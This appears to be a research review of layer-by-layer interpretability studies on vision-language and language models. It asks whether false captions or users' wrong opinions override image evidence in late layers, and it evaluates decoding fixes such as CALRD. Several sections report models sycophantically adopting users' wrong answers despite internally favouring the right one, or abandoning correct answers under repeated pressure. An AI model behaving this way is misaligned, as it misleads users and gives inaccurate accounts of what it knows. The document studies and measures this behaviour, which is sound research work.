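Image evidence probably arrives at roughly the same depth when the image contradicts a claim as when it contradicts memory. Vankadaru and DuTell found that it arrived in the same band of layers, or the next one, whether or not the image conflicted with memory. In a model like Gemma-3, much of this evidence passes through the question tokens before reaching the answer position, so a false caption placed after the image could still affect it on the way.

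The order in which the answers appear is less likely to carry over to false claims. A model can retrieve "yellow" from its own weights as soon as it processes the word "banana", which may be why the memory answer often leads in early layers. But a false claim that the banana is brown comes from the prompt, so attention has to bring in "brown", just as it has to bring in the evidence from the image. Ortu and colleagues found that attention favours the image and feed-forward parts favour memory, and that pattern therefore can't apply unchanged to false claims.

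How often models follow the image over memory is also unlikely to predict how often they follow it over a false claim, because they follow written statements more readily than images. *Seeing or Knowing?* paired each unusual image with a sentence stating the same thing, for example that the Eiffel Tower stands in a desert. When six models were told to ignore what they had learned and answer from the sentence or the image, they succeeded 73.9% of the time with the sentence and 45.7% with the image. When told to ignore the sentence or the image and answer from memory, they succeeded about 69% of the time in both cases. This suggests that a false caption would draw models away from the image more than memory does, although the test didn't set images against sentences.

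A false statement may also weaken the memory answer. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) tested seven models by giving them a false fact about a celebrity, a building or an artwork, then asking about that fact with the subject either named or shown in a picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the artist it remembered instead of the one in the false statement in 4% of cases when the prompt named the artwork and in 52% when it showed the artwork.

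To find out why, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name to the false statement. Memory answers became much more likely, but most of this increase disappeared when the researchers restored the feed-forward outputs from the normal run. The false statement therefore suppressed recall in the feed-forward parts. Blocking attention made little difference when a picture showed the subject. Paraselli and colleagues argue that a model takes longer to identify a pictured subject, and by then the statement can no longer suppress recall.

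The question about the banana names it. If colours work the same way, a caption calling the banana brown would make the model less likely to retrieve "yellow" from memory. In Conflict-VQA, where image and memory often agree, memory would then be a less likely source of any early lead for the image answer. This effect may not hold for every model, since Gemma-3-27B showed little difference between named and pictured subjects.

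## Whether a middle-layer lead shows that the model favoured the image

In the banana example, "yellow" scores higher than "brown" from the early layers onward, which Li and colleagues interpret as a preference for the image. The lead could also come from the word "banana" in the question, from how common the two colour words are, or from an error in the logit lens. A researcher can distinguish these explanations by changing the image, the claim or the lens, because they predict different results.

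### How probable the leading answer is

The Modal Dominance Ratio (MDR) compares the two answers only with each other. If "yellow" has a probability of 0.6 and "brown" 0.15, MDR is the logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If the probabilities are 0.004 and 0.001, MDR is also 1.39, although other words have 99.5% of the probability. If the model stopped at that layer, it would probably answer "yellow" in the first case but almost certainly output some other word in the second.

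In the early layers both probabilities are usually tiny, so one can be several times the other without either word being a serious candidate.

Ranks and absolute probabilities show whether a lead is more than a ratio of two tiny numbers. The lead for "yellow" is, because the word ranks first in the whole vocabulary at layers 19 to 21. For the other failures, Li and colleagues report the probability of the word that ranks first at the transition layer. That probability is usually high at the transition layer and much lower at the final layer, so many failures do involve the loss of a strong candidate. But they don't report how often that candidate is the image answer.

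A better report would give the share of failures in which the image answer ranks near the top at each layer, along with the answer's average probability there. *iLens* compares lenses in a similar way, by how often the target word is among the top ten and how much probability it has.

### Sorting items by their final answer

Li and colleagues put an item in the failure group if the model gave the claimed answer as its final answer, so MDR must be negative at the last layer for every item in that group. If the group's average is zero or higher at any earlier layer, the curve will appear to reverse, whatever caused the earlier value.

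Suppose that, up to layer 20, MDR has nothing to do with the image and averages 0.3 in all items because the image answers are slightly more common words. Suppose it then ends near −3 when the model gives the claimed answer and near 3 when it gives the image answer. Across the transition, MDR would fall in nearly all failures and rise in nearly all correct answers, which is close to the published figures of 85% and 89%.

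Sorting guarantees that the failures end on the claimed answer, but it doesn't push their earlier values above zero. If anything, these items should lean slightly towards the claimed answer in earlier layers too. A clear lead in the middle layers must therefore have another source, which may or may not be the image.

One way to find out is to swap the two answers. A researcher would pair the yellow banana described as brown with a brown banana described as yellow. At a given layer, let $b$ be the lead that "yellow" has over "brown" whatever the picture and caption show, $v$ the effect of the image, and $t$ the effect of the claim. If these effects add up, then

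$$\text{MDR}_{\text{yellow banana}} = b + v - t, \qquad \text{MDR}_{\text{brown banana}} = -b + v - t$$

The average of the two values is $v - t$, the image's effect minus the claim's, and half their difference is $b$. If MDR were 1.2 for the yellow banana and −0.8 for the brown one, $v - t$ would be only 0.2 and $b$ would be 1, so most of the lead for "yellow" would come from a default. The effects may not add up exactly, but Barua and colleagues found that a similar formula predicted final answers well in three of their four models.

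Conflict-VQA allows part of this analysis, because every item has a true and a false description. With the true description, MDR would be $b + v + t$, so half the difference in MDR between the two prompts gives the effect of the claim at each layer. The comparison must use the same items in both conditions, but the published curves compare groups of items sorted by outcome. To separate $b$ from $v$, researchers also need to change or remove the image.

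Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt avoided the selection problem in their study of language-only models, *Overthinking the Truth* (2023). Each prompt contained worked examples of a classification task, with either correct or wrong labels, followed by a new case. They applied the logit lens at every layer and compared accuracy between the two kinds of prompt, without sorting the cases by the model's answer. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar for both until about layer 13 or 14, then diverged on all but two datasets.

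When Halawi and colleagues gave GPT-J wrong labels, its average accuracy over 14 datasets was 37.4% at the last layer but 47.7% when they read the answer after layer 16. With correct labels, accuracy was 65.5% at the last layer and 64.0% after layer 16. Reading from an earlier layer also raised accuracy in their ten other models when the labels were wrong. Accuracy can therefore fall in late layers even when cases are not selected by outcome. Running the same test on vision-language models would mean plotting how often the image answer leads at each layer across all the false descriptions, including those after which the model still gives the image answer.

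Feng and colleagues provide another useful baseline, also in language-only models. On neutral prompts, which contain no user opinion, they took the logit of the answer the model gives to that prompt and subtracted the logit of the answer it gives when the opinion is added. The difference stayed near zero through the early and middle layers, then rose sharply. Part of the final rise follows from the measure itself, because the first logit belongs to the answer the model ends up giving. The near-zero difference in the early and middle layers does not, and it shows that neither answer had an average lead there.

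### When the image evidence arrives

A lead at the answer position can't come from the image until image evidence has reached that position. Vankadaru and DuTell measured a crossing depth of 0.57 in LLaVA-NeXT, or about layer 18 in a 32-layer model. When they replaced the states of single layers instead of bands of layers, crossings came 0.03 to 0.07 later, which would be around layer 19 or 20.

This timing fits "yellow" ranking first at layers 19 to 21. It doesn't fit the lead in the shallow layers, and it is hard to reconcile with the lead peaking at layer 15. In the related LLaVA-1.5, the answer position carried only 11% of the image's effect at that depth.

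That 11% could still matter, because it measures an effect on the final answer. A small amount of evidence may move the lens scores more at layer 15 than at later layers, since the final normalisation enlarges a short vector. The crossing also comes from memory conflicts, where the prompt contained no false caption. The layer numbers are therefore a reason to doubt the earliest leads, but they do not set a fixed cutoff.

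The timing also affects the measured shift across the transition. The median transition is at about layer 24. Three quarters of the layers in the "before" average come before layer 18 if the average starts at layer 1, and roughly half do if it starts at the stability onset. Much of the "before" value therefore comes from layers where the answer position holds little image evidence.

Other findings of early right answers can be checked against the same timetable. In captions by LLaVA-1.5, Wang and colleagues found that true words most often beat the false one at layers 20 to 28, late enough for the image to be responsible. In Zhang's yes-no questions about objects, LLaVA-1.5's apparent signal was strongest about a third of the way through, around layer 11, where the answer position had at most 1% of the image's effect in the memory conflicts. Qwen2.5-VL's signal was strongest halfway through,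 well before its crossing at 0.73. Almost all of the right answers to Zhang's questions were "yes", and the early timing supports the suspicion that the models were answering "yes" by default.

A direct test would compare the original photograph with a gray copy at every layer, keeping the false caption the same:

$$E_\ell = \text{MDR}_\ell(\text{original}) - \text{MDR}_\ell(\text{gray copy})$$

$E_\ell$ is the part of the lead that depends on visible colour. If it is near zero at layer 15 and large at layer 20, the lead for "yellow" has another source at layer 15 but reflects the picture at layer 20.

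Any lead that remains with the gray copy could still depend on the photograph, because the banana keeps its shape. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that linear probes can recover an object's usual colour from grayscale images. A model could therefore get "yellow" from recognising a banana, even if the picture contains no yellow. Removing the photograph would rule this out, but the model could still get "yellow" from the word "banana" in the question.

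When the claim reaches the answer position also matters. If "brown" gets there several layers after "yellow", it will take the lead late even if no layer suppresses the image answer. Researchers could measure this timing by replacing the hidden states at the caption's tokens with those from the true description, one band of layers at a time, and doing the same at the answer position. Conflict-VQA's pairs suit this test when the true and false details have the same number of tokens.

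### What the lens can get wrong

Normalisation can change which answer leads, because it multiplies each coordinate $h_j$ by a learned weight $g_j$. In LLaVA-1.6, "yellow" leads when

$$\sum_j g_j\, h_j\, (w_j^{\text{yellow}} - w_j^{\text{brown}}) > 0$$

where the $w_j$ are the unembedding's entries for each word. Take a vector with only two coordinates, 3 and 2, and let the differences between the words' entries be 1 and −1. Without the weights, the sum is 1 and "yellow" leads. With weights of 0.5 and 1, it is −0.5 and "brown" leads.

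Li and colleagues' printed formula and pseudocode both omit the normalisation step, though they may only have left it out of the notation. Their decoder is supposed to reproduce the model's ordinary output when its correction is zero, which requires a normalised state at the last layer. If their program normalised only that layer, the middle layers would be on a different scale. The code, which they promised to release on publication, would show what they did. Such an error could distort the early lead for "yellow", but a change of scale at the last layer alone couldn't explain a reversal after layer 21.

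Even with correct normalisation, the logit lens can systematically favour some words. Belrose and colleagues averaged each word's probability over many stretches of text, once for a middle layer and once for the final output, and measured the divergence between the two averages. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two language models of very different sizes, differed by 0.0068 bits. In two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens often ranked the input word first in more than half of the layers.

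These are language models without vision, and the bias may be smaller in LLaVA. The bias affects MDR only if it favours one answer over the other. But if the lens at layer 15 adds one point to "yellow" relative to "brown" regardless of context, MDR will be one point too high. The answer swap corrects for this, because the extra point is part of $b$.

The tuned lens has much less of this bias, but its training could hide a late override. At layer 15 the vector may already contain the false claim in a form that later layers convert into "brown". A tuned lens learns to use whatever predicts the final word, so it could rank "brown" first before the model's own layers have made that conversion. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports a related argument by Gurnee and colleagues that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps.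 *iLens* excludes the tuned lens from its comparisons partly for this reason.

The same training could also create an apparent override. The correction is usually fitted on ordinary text, where a passage about a banana's colour often continues with "yellow", and the lens might show "yellow" in the lead at layer 15 for that reason alone. When the later layers produce "brown", the curves would cross even if the image had contributed nothing.

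The tuned lens can still show accuracy falling in the late layers, though. Belrose and colleagues used it to repeat the test with wrongly labelled examples in BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models. Accuracy still peaked at an early layer, then fell to chance by the last layer. Since the logit lens and the tuned lens have different errors, a reversal that appears under both is more convincing than one that appears under either alone.

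No published study seems to have applied a tuned lens to a vision-language model given false claims about an image. In the closest study, *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) trained lenses on text for Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and a LLaVA-1.6 model. They asked the models whether an object was in the picture and recorded the scores of "yes" and "no" at every layer. Using only these scores, probes could recover much of the information about the scene, including details that the researchers hadn't asked about.

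Two pictures can therefore produce different curves for reasons unrelated to the answer. In an answer swap, the second picture should ideally be the same photograph with only the banana's colour changed.

*iLens* offers a further check that needs no training. It runs the vector from one position and layer through the remaining layers but blocks attention to every other position, so the result depends only on what that vector already contained. If the vector from layer 15 led to "yellow" in isolation but "brown" in the normal run, later attention to other positions must have made the difference. If it led to "brown" both times, the vector already contained enough to produce the claimed answer, even though "yellow" ranked higher under the logit lens.

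By default, the method weakens the layers beyond 80% of the network's depth, because late layers tend to shift towards predicting the next word. That setting would have to be off here, since the question is about the late layers. Blocking attention can also produce vectors unlike those in a normal run, so this check should supplement the image controls.

### Default answers and common words

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that early layers of language models rank very common words highly, as statistical guesses, and that later layers replace them with words that fit the context. An answer could therefore lead early because it is the more common word, before the model has used any evidence.

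This could affect the average MDR in Conflict-VQA. The image answers come from existing questions, while the claimed answers, such as "three" in place of "two", were made up for the test. If the image answers are more common words on average, MDR will tend to be positive in the early layers even without a photograph. Researchers could match the two answers for frequency, or use each word equally often as the image answer and as the claimed answer.

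Li and colleagues describe the test as open-ended, but they instructed GPT-4o to convert position and activity questions into yes-no questions. With the presence questions, up to three of the six types may therefore compare "yes" with "no". A tendency to answer "yes" by default would raise MDR where "yes" is the image's answer and lower it where "yes" is the claim's answer. Averaging over the types could hide both effects, so each type should have its own curve.

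There are two similar ways to correct for a default. One, which Halawi and colleagues used for two-way classification, is to compare the correct label's probability with that label's median probability over the whole dataset. If a model's median probability for "yes" is 0.8, a probability of 0.7 counts as leaning towards "no".

Vankadaru and DuTell made such a correction on NaturalBench, a set of photographs paired so that the same yes-no question has a different answer for each. They subtracted the score of "no" from the score of "yes" at layer 19, then subtracted the median of this difference. In three LLaVA models, the corrected score predicted the final answer with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.98 when the photograph contradicted the answer that the model gave without it. The score also predicted the final answer among the "yes" items alone and among the "no" items alone. A middle-layer lead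 can therefore be informative after a correction for the default, at least at a layer late enough for image evidence to have reached it.

### Repeating the test without the image

Removing the image is the simplest way to test whether a lead depends on it. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did this using questions about the relative positions of two objects, without false claims. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, linear probes decoded the correct direction from the last prompt token with 85% accuracy for left and right and 94% for above and below, so the vertical signal looked stronger.

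The researchers then replaced each picture with a plain gray image. The model's accuracy on left and right fell from 82% to 49%, about chance. On above and below it was 59% with the picture and 60% without it. The model mostly answered "above" by default, so the probe's success on above and below was not evidence that the model was using the picture.

Amplifying the vertical signal inside the model raised accuracy from 59% to 79%. The same change raised accuracy almost as much with the gray image, by 19 points compared with 21, so the gain can't come from visual evidence and doesn't confirm that the model had unused visual knowledge.

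A model might behave oddly with a blank image simply because such input is unusual. Liao and colleagues therefore also used black images, noise, scrambled pictures and real photographs that didn't match the question. With the mismatched photographs, accuracy on "above" and "below" items, adjusted for their unequal numbers, was 68.6%, compared with 69.8% with the correct photographs. On left and right, accuracy again fell to about chance.

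When Vankadaru and DuTell applied the blank-image check to memory conflicts, nearly all the image answers of three LLaVA models disappeared, so those final answers depended on the picture. With false captions, the check should cover the middle layers too. The researcher would keep the caption and question the same but replace the photograph with a blank image, then with a mismatched one. If "yellow" still led at layer 15 but no longer ranked first at layers 19 to 21, the early lead would be a default and the later one would come from the photograph.

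## Whether a user's opinion acts like a false caption

Unlike a false caption, a user's opinion shows which answer the user would welcome. "I think the banana is brown" is slightly weaker evidence than a caption making the same claim, because "I think" expresses doubt. If a model still follows the user more readily than the caption, the strength of the evidence alone can't explain the difference, but a learned tendency to agree with users might.

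Most layer-by-layer studies of user opinions use language-only models. These models receive no image, so the studies examine conflicts between a user's opinion and what the model learned in training.

### False examples in the prompt

The idea that a model first has the right answer and then loses it in the late layers comes from Halawi and colleagues' work with wrongly labelled examples. They called the effect *overthinking*.

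The researchers traced much of the harm from wrong labels to attention. In GPT-J, switching off only the attention heads after layer 16 raised average accuracy with wrong labels by about 10 points, almost as much as switching off those layers entirely. Switching off only the feed-forward parts raised it by less than one point. Some of the late heads, named *false induction heads*, attend to earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. If the prompt labels tomatoes and garlic as "sport", such a head promotes "sport" for a beet. Removing five of these heads narrowed the accuracy gap between right and wrong labels by an average of 38.9%.

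These prompts contain wrong labels rather than a user's opinion, however, and nobody in them asks for agreement. Each class also had the same wrong label throughout a prompt, so a model that applied the pattern was arguably doing the task correctly. Halawi and colleagues checked this on one dataset by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Accuracy still fell in the late layers, but decoding from an earlier layer no longer beat chance, so the early correct answers had depended on what the labels meant.

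### A stated opinion in language-only models

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang and colleagues gave seven language models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic subjects. When the user stated a wrong opinion, the models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average.

The researchers then applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At each layer they rescaled the logits of the four letters into a *decision score*:

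$$DS_\ell(x) = \frac{z_\ell(x) - \min_k z_\ell(k)}{\max_k z_\ell(k) - \min_k z_\ell(k)}$$

The highest-ranked letter scores 1 and the lowest scores 0. In Llama's first ten layers, the scores were similar with and without the user's opinion. The scores diverged around layers 16 to 19, where the right answer began to score higher without the opinion and the user's answer began to score higher with it. When the opinion was present, the right answer never scored far above the other answers.

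"Overridden" in the title therefore means that the opinion kept a preference from forming, as distinct from late override. That preference did form in a separate run without the opinion. The scores are averages, so the right answer may still have led briefly on some questions. They also don't measure the size of a lead, since the top letter scores 1 whether it is ahead by 0.1 or by 10.

Wang and colleagues also copied hidden states between the runs with and without the user's opinion. Copying from the run without the opinion into the run with it lowered Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. They made the swap at layer 32, the last layer, because the two runs' lens distributions differed most there. A swap at the last layer should change the answer wherever in the network the opinion took effect, so the test adds little to the evidence about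 layers 16 to 19.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* used only questions that a model answered correctly without the user's opinion but incorrectly with it. A late override of the right answer should be easiest to find in these cases. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens gave each of the four answer letters a probability of about 25% up to layer 16. From layer 17, the probability of the user's answer rose without the right answer leading first.

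The opinion reached the last token earlier than that. The researchers replaced the last token's state, one layer at a time, with its state from the run without the opinion, and this began to restore the right answer from about layer 12. For comparison, they swapped the letters of two options, which changes the correct letter without adding an opinion. Replacing the state then had almost no effect before layer 17. From layer 12 to layer 16, the last token therefore held information about the opinion that the lens didn't detect.

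The multiple-choice format could also hide an early right answer. The lens tracks the letter "D", but a model may represent the answer as helium several layers before converting it to a letter. An open-ended question, like the one about the banana's colour, would be a fairer test of late override.

A small set of attention heads before layer 17 carried the opinion in Llama. Removing a few of them eliminated most of the model's agreement with the user and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads. Eight of Llama's ten most important heads were the same for open-ended questions, for opinions in a second turn, and for opinions that described the answer without naming it, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. But the study didn't test an impersonal claim such as "The answer is B", so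 these heads may carry any claim about the answer, including one from a caption.

### From 2 to 70 billion parameters

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models register a user's mistake and agree regardless. The prompts state an answer to a trivia question and ask, "Am I correct?" Pandey applied the logit lens to three models and measured the log-odds between the two possible replies. At each layer, the average for prompts where the model agreed with the mistake was then subtracted from the average for prompts where it resisted:

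$$\mathrm{DIFF}_\ell = \text{mean}_{\text{resisted}} - \text{mean}_{\text{agreed}}$$

| Model | Highest DIFF | Layer | DIFF at the last layer | Peak above the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.12 | 19 of 26 | 8.87 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.60 | 30 of 32 | 3.49 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.86 | 80 of 80 | 1.86 | 0% |

Pandey interprets the peaks as late override in the smaller models, and the missing peak in Llama-3.1-70B as a sign that larger models spread the process over many layers. But late override is a change within one prompt, and DIFF can peak without it because it compares two groups of prompts. Suppose the log-odds of the right reply over agreement fell from 10 to 5 on the prompts where the model resisted, and rose from −10 to −4 on those where it agreed. DIFF would fall from 20 to 9, close to Gemma's figures, even though the model favoured agreement throughout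 on the second group. A separate curve for that group would show whether the model ever favoured the right reply before agreeing.

Mistral's peak also comes so late that only two layers remain in which an override could occur. The three models belong to different families, so the difference may not be due to size.

Pandey also tested attention heads that respond both to false statements and to users' mistakes. Silencing them in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements true or false stayed at about 70%. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the corresponding heads lowered agreement by 61 points, so their role differs between models. Pandey chose these heads by comparing wrong opinions with right ones, which picks out a signal for whether the user is mistaken. The opinion heads in *Tracing mechanisms* instead carry the answer the user prefers.

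### While the model reasons

Feng and colleagues tracked three language models as they wrote out their reasoning. These were ordinary chat models prompted to think step by step, rather than models trained specifically to reason. The instruction alone made them favour the user's answer less, before they had written anything.

The researchers then divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts and applied a tuned lens at each. In some cases the model moved from the user's answer to the one it gave without the opinion, and in others it moved the opposite way. In some it leaned increasingly towards the user's answer, and in the rest it stayed with its original answer. The researchers had sorted the cases by the answers the model gave with and without reasoning, which partly determines the end points, and a tuned lens is biased towards the final output. The shifts still suggest that the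 state at the end of the prompt doesn't determine the final answer.

Reasoning before answering usually reduced agreement with the user's opinion. Of the questions Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly when no opinion was given, it switched to the user's wrong answer on 38.3% when it answered directly and 8.2% when it reasoned first. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, reasoning raised the rate from 8.1% to 17.2%. When a model returned to its original answer, its written reasoning usually ignored the user's opinion. If a vision-language model reasons before it answers, a lens applied at the end of the prompt will therefore miss much of how it reaches its answer.

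### Weighing an opinion or going along with it

If a model treats an opinion as evidence, the opinion's influence should depend on how reliable its source is, whether or not that source is the user. A sycophantic model should instead give the user's opinion more weight than a third party's.

Wang and colleagues' results favour the explanation that models agree with users to please them. Whether users called themselves beginners or experts changed agreement by at most 4.4% in any model, while first-person opinions produced on average 13.6% more agreement than third-person ones. Feng and colleagues found nearly the reverse in Qwen2.5-7B. On questions it had answered correctly when the prompt contained no opinion, the model adopted a wrong answer 83.9% of the time when "a Stanford professor" suggested it, compared with 38.3% when the user did. In Llama-3.1-8B the two rates were almost equal.

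Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated these influences more carefully. They tested 13 versions of language models, from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to finished chat models. The same answer came from the user, from a professor, from a note lying on a desk, or from nobody at all ("The answer is B"). For each claim $s$ they measured the *push*, which is how much of the model's initial lead the claim removes:

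$$\text{push}(s) = \log \frac{p_0(\text{own answer})}{p_0(\text{claimed answer})} - \log \frac{p_s(\text{own answer})}{p_s(\text{claimed answer})}$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability without the claim and $p_s$ is the probability with it. If the lead falls from 3 to 1, the push is 2, even though the answer stays the same. Counting only changed answers would miss this shift and make a model with large initial leads seem less open to influence than it is.

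Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and ranked the sources in the same order as the chat models built on it. Base models haven't been trained on human approval, so that training can't be the source of this deference. They may still have learned to agree from conversations in their training text, but an opinion given with the question does seem to work much like any other claim.

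An objection to an answer the model has already given has different effects from an opinion stated with the question. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while all later versions changed their answers more often. *Tracing mechanisms* also found that only four of the ten most important heads were the same for bare doubt as for a stated opinion. Some of the heads specific to doubt appear to suppress the model's original answer. An opinion is therefore most likely to act like a false caption when the user states it with the question.

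### Opinions about images

Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, compared how strongly a user's opinion affects answers about images and about text. They took yes-no questions about images and added opinions such as "I think the answer is [wrong answer] but I'm really not sure". For the text version, they replaced the image with a description containing the right answer, such as "An image of a boy wearing a blue shirt" for a question about the shirt's colour. The table gives the share of answers that flipped after the user gave an opinion.

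| Model | Flips with the image | Flips with the description |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 19.44% | 13.54% |
| InternVL2-Llama3-76B | 13.06% | 0.14% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 15.56% | 5.00% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.68% | 2.08% |
| GPT-4o | 12.36% | 7.5% |

Pi and colleagues attribute the gap to models' lower confidence about images. When they reduced the image resolution, the flip rate rose. A model that weighs the opinion against the image should behave this way. In the experiment with coloured shapes, models also followed a false sentence more often when they were less certain about the picture. The gap could therefore arise without any tendency to please the user, although uncertainty might also strengthen such a tendency.

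GPT-4o's results are harder to explain as a weighing of evidence. Its score on images rose from 677 to 714 when the user suggested the wrong answer, but fell to 565 when the user doubted the right one. Yet on a yes-no question, "I think the answer is no" and "I don't think the answer is yes" mean practically the same thing.

Studies with longer conversations have to separate agreement with the user from a tendency to change answers whenever questioned. In *PRISM-VLM* (2026), the user asks 42 compact models to reconsider twice before suggesting a specific false answer. The models abandoned 20.0% of their correct answers at the first request, and only 64.3% remained correct until the suggestion. Of the answers that changed after the suggestion, 86% changed to the suggested answer. In *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), agreement rates after two rounds of pressure ranged from 3.7% to 99.5% across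 12 models, with no consistent relation to model size.

### Seeing before reading

In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested whether a model does better if it describes the image before it gets the false text. Half of their 998 cases use strange images from the WHOOPS collection, and half use ordinary photographs. Each case has a question and a sentence that is true, false or irrelevant. For the strange images, the false sentence supports what people would normally expect, so the text and the model's prior knowledge both contradict the image.

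In the staged versions, the model first describes the image, then answers in a second call that includes its description and the sentence. The table gives accuracy on the strange images. All columns except the first show results with the false sentence.

| Model | Image only | Image and text together | Staged, text available from the start | Staged, text withheld at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
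| Gemini 2.5 | 56.3% | 66.7% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

The last two columns isolate the effect of withholding the text. Withholding it improves GPT-5.1's result by 20.5 points and those of four other models by only 3.5 to 8.2 points, but makes Kimi-K2.5's worse. Most of GPT-5.1's improvement over the joint prompt comes from working in two stages.

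Only GPT-5.1 did worse with the false text than with the image alone. The joint prompt also told models to give priority to the image, which may be why the others improved. GPT-5.1's low score also depends on how the false text is worded. It reached 68.0% on the joint prompt for 100 of the strange images when GPT-4o, instead of Gemini, wrote the false sentences.

"Before" here refers to the order of calls, not layers. If late override is right, writing a description early could preserve the image-based answer before later layers replace it. But withholding the text would also help if the text influenced the answer from the first layer it reached, so the accuracy figures fit both explanations.

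### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied a lens to a vision-language model while a user gives a wrong opinion about an image. Papers with "sycophancy" in their titles do not always test user opinions. Eldagla and colleagues used mismatched X-ray reports, Hong and Quan used blank images, and Lai and Huang's "contextual sycophancy" means following an external sentence. *Talked Out of the Truth* studies user pressure on multimodal models, but it looks for agreement in the written reasoning and the answer.

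The experiment would use one photograph of a yellow banana and one question about its colour. Only the sentence between them would change:

- no sentence
- "One possible colour is brown."
- "The banana is brown."
- "A stranger thinks the banana is brown."
- "I think the banana is brown."

At each layer, the researcher would measure how much of the lead for "yellow" a sentence removes:

$$\text{push}_\ell(s) = \mathrm{MDR}_\ell(\text{no sentence}) - \mathrm{MDR}_\ell(s)$$

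The second sentence only mentions the colour, so its push is a baseline for the effect of the word "brown". The stranger and the user make the same claim with the same degree of doubt. If their pushes are equal at every layer, the model treats the user's view like anyone else's. If the pushes are equal until layer 20 and the user's is larger after that, the late layers add something specific to the user. Suppose the lead for "yellow" at the last layer is 3 without a sentence, 1 with the stranger's opinion and −0.5 with the user's. The stranger's push is then 2 and the user's is 3.5, and the extra 1.5 is due to who holds the opinion.

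The impersonal sentence stands in for a caption and makes a stronger claim than "I think" does, so it should shift the answer of a model that responds only to evidence at least as much. Comparing the same model before and after training on human preferences would show whether any extra effect of the user's opinion comes from that training. Researchers could also identify the attention heads that carry the opinion and remove them when the prompt contains only a caption. If the model then stops following the caption, opinions and captions affect the answer through the same heads.

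## Whether putting the middle-layer answer back corrects the output

If late override causes most failures, a decoder that restores the middle-layer answer should correct most of them. Li and colleagues built such a decoder, CALRD (Conflict-Aware Layer Reference Decoding). It needs no training and changes only the scores the model uses to pick its next word. In their own tests with false text, it removed a net 7 to 14% of the errors under greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring word.

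### How CALRD works

The decoder doesn't know which word is the image answer, so it can't use the Modal Dominance Ratio. It looks instead for a word that was probable at a middle layer and lost that probability by the end:

1. Decode the answer position at every layer and find the transition layer, the last layer before the sharpest change in the distribution.
2. Take the top-ranked word $w^*$ at that layer. Its probability there is the *anchor confidence* $D$.
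3. Divide the word's probability at the last layer by $D$. The result, capped at 1, is its *retention* $\rho$.
4. Compute the *correction strength*, $\lambda = D(1-\rho)$.
5. Blend the logits of the two layers and pick the next word from the result:

$$z' = (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{last}} + \lambda\, z_{\text{transition}}$$

Suppose "yellow" has a probability of 0.8 at the transition layer and 0.08 at the last layer. Confidence is 0.8, retention is 0.1, and the correction strength is 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72. If "yellow" leads "brown" by 2 logits at the transition layer and trails it by 2 at the last, its blended lead is 0.72 × 2 − 0.28 × 2 = 0.88, and the model answers "yellow".

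A weaker middle-layer answer may not be enough to correct the output. If "yellow" had a probability of 0.4 and a lead of 1 at the transition layer, and the final values were the same, the correction strength would be 0.32 and "brown" would stay ahead by about 1.

CALRD restores whichever word had the highest probability at the transition layer, even if that word is wrong. If the late layers had correctly replaced "brown" with "yellow", confidence and retention could look the same as when a correct word is replaced with a wrong one, and CALRD would push the model back towards "brown". Li and colleagues report that this is uncommon in LLaVA-1.6, because the transition-layer word usually keeps its probability when the model answers correctly.

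### The share of errors removed

Li and colleagues tested CALRD on all of Conflict-VQA and on PhD-icc, a set of 16,844 pairs of yes-no questions accompanied by incorrect text. The table gives accuracy under greedy decoding. The share of errors removed is the gain in accuracy divided by the original error rate.

| Model | Conflict-VQA: plain → CALRD | Errors removed | PhD-icc: plain → CALRD | Errors removed |
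|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 39.61% → 44.12% | 7% | 41.08% → 49.62% | 14% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.20% → 41.90% | 9% | 27.72% → 36.35% | 12% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 42.35% → 49.51% | 12% | 28.23% → 36.52% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 65.61% → 70.15% | 13% | 51.30% → 56.20% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.58% → 77.42% | 8% | 60.32% → 63.68% | 8% |

In LLaVA-1.6, 85% of the failures shifted towards the claimed answer, yet CALRD removes only 12% of that model's errors on Conflict-VQA.

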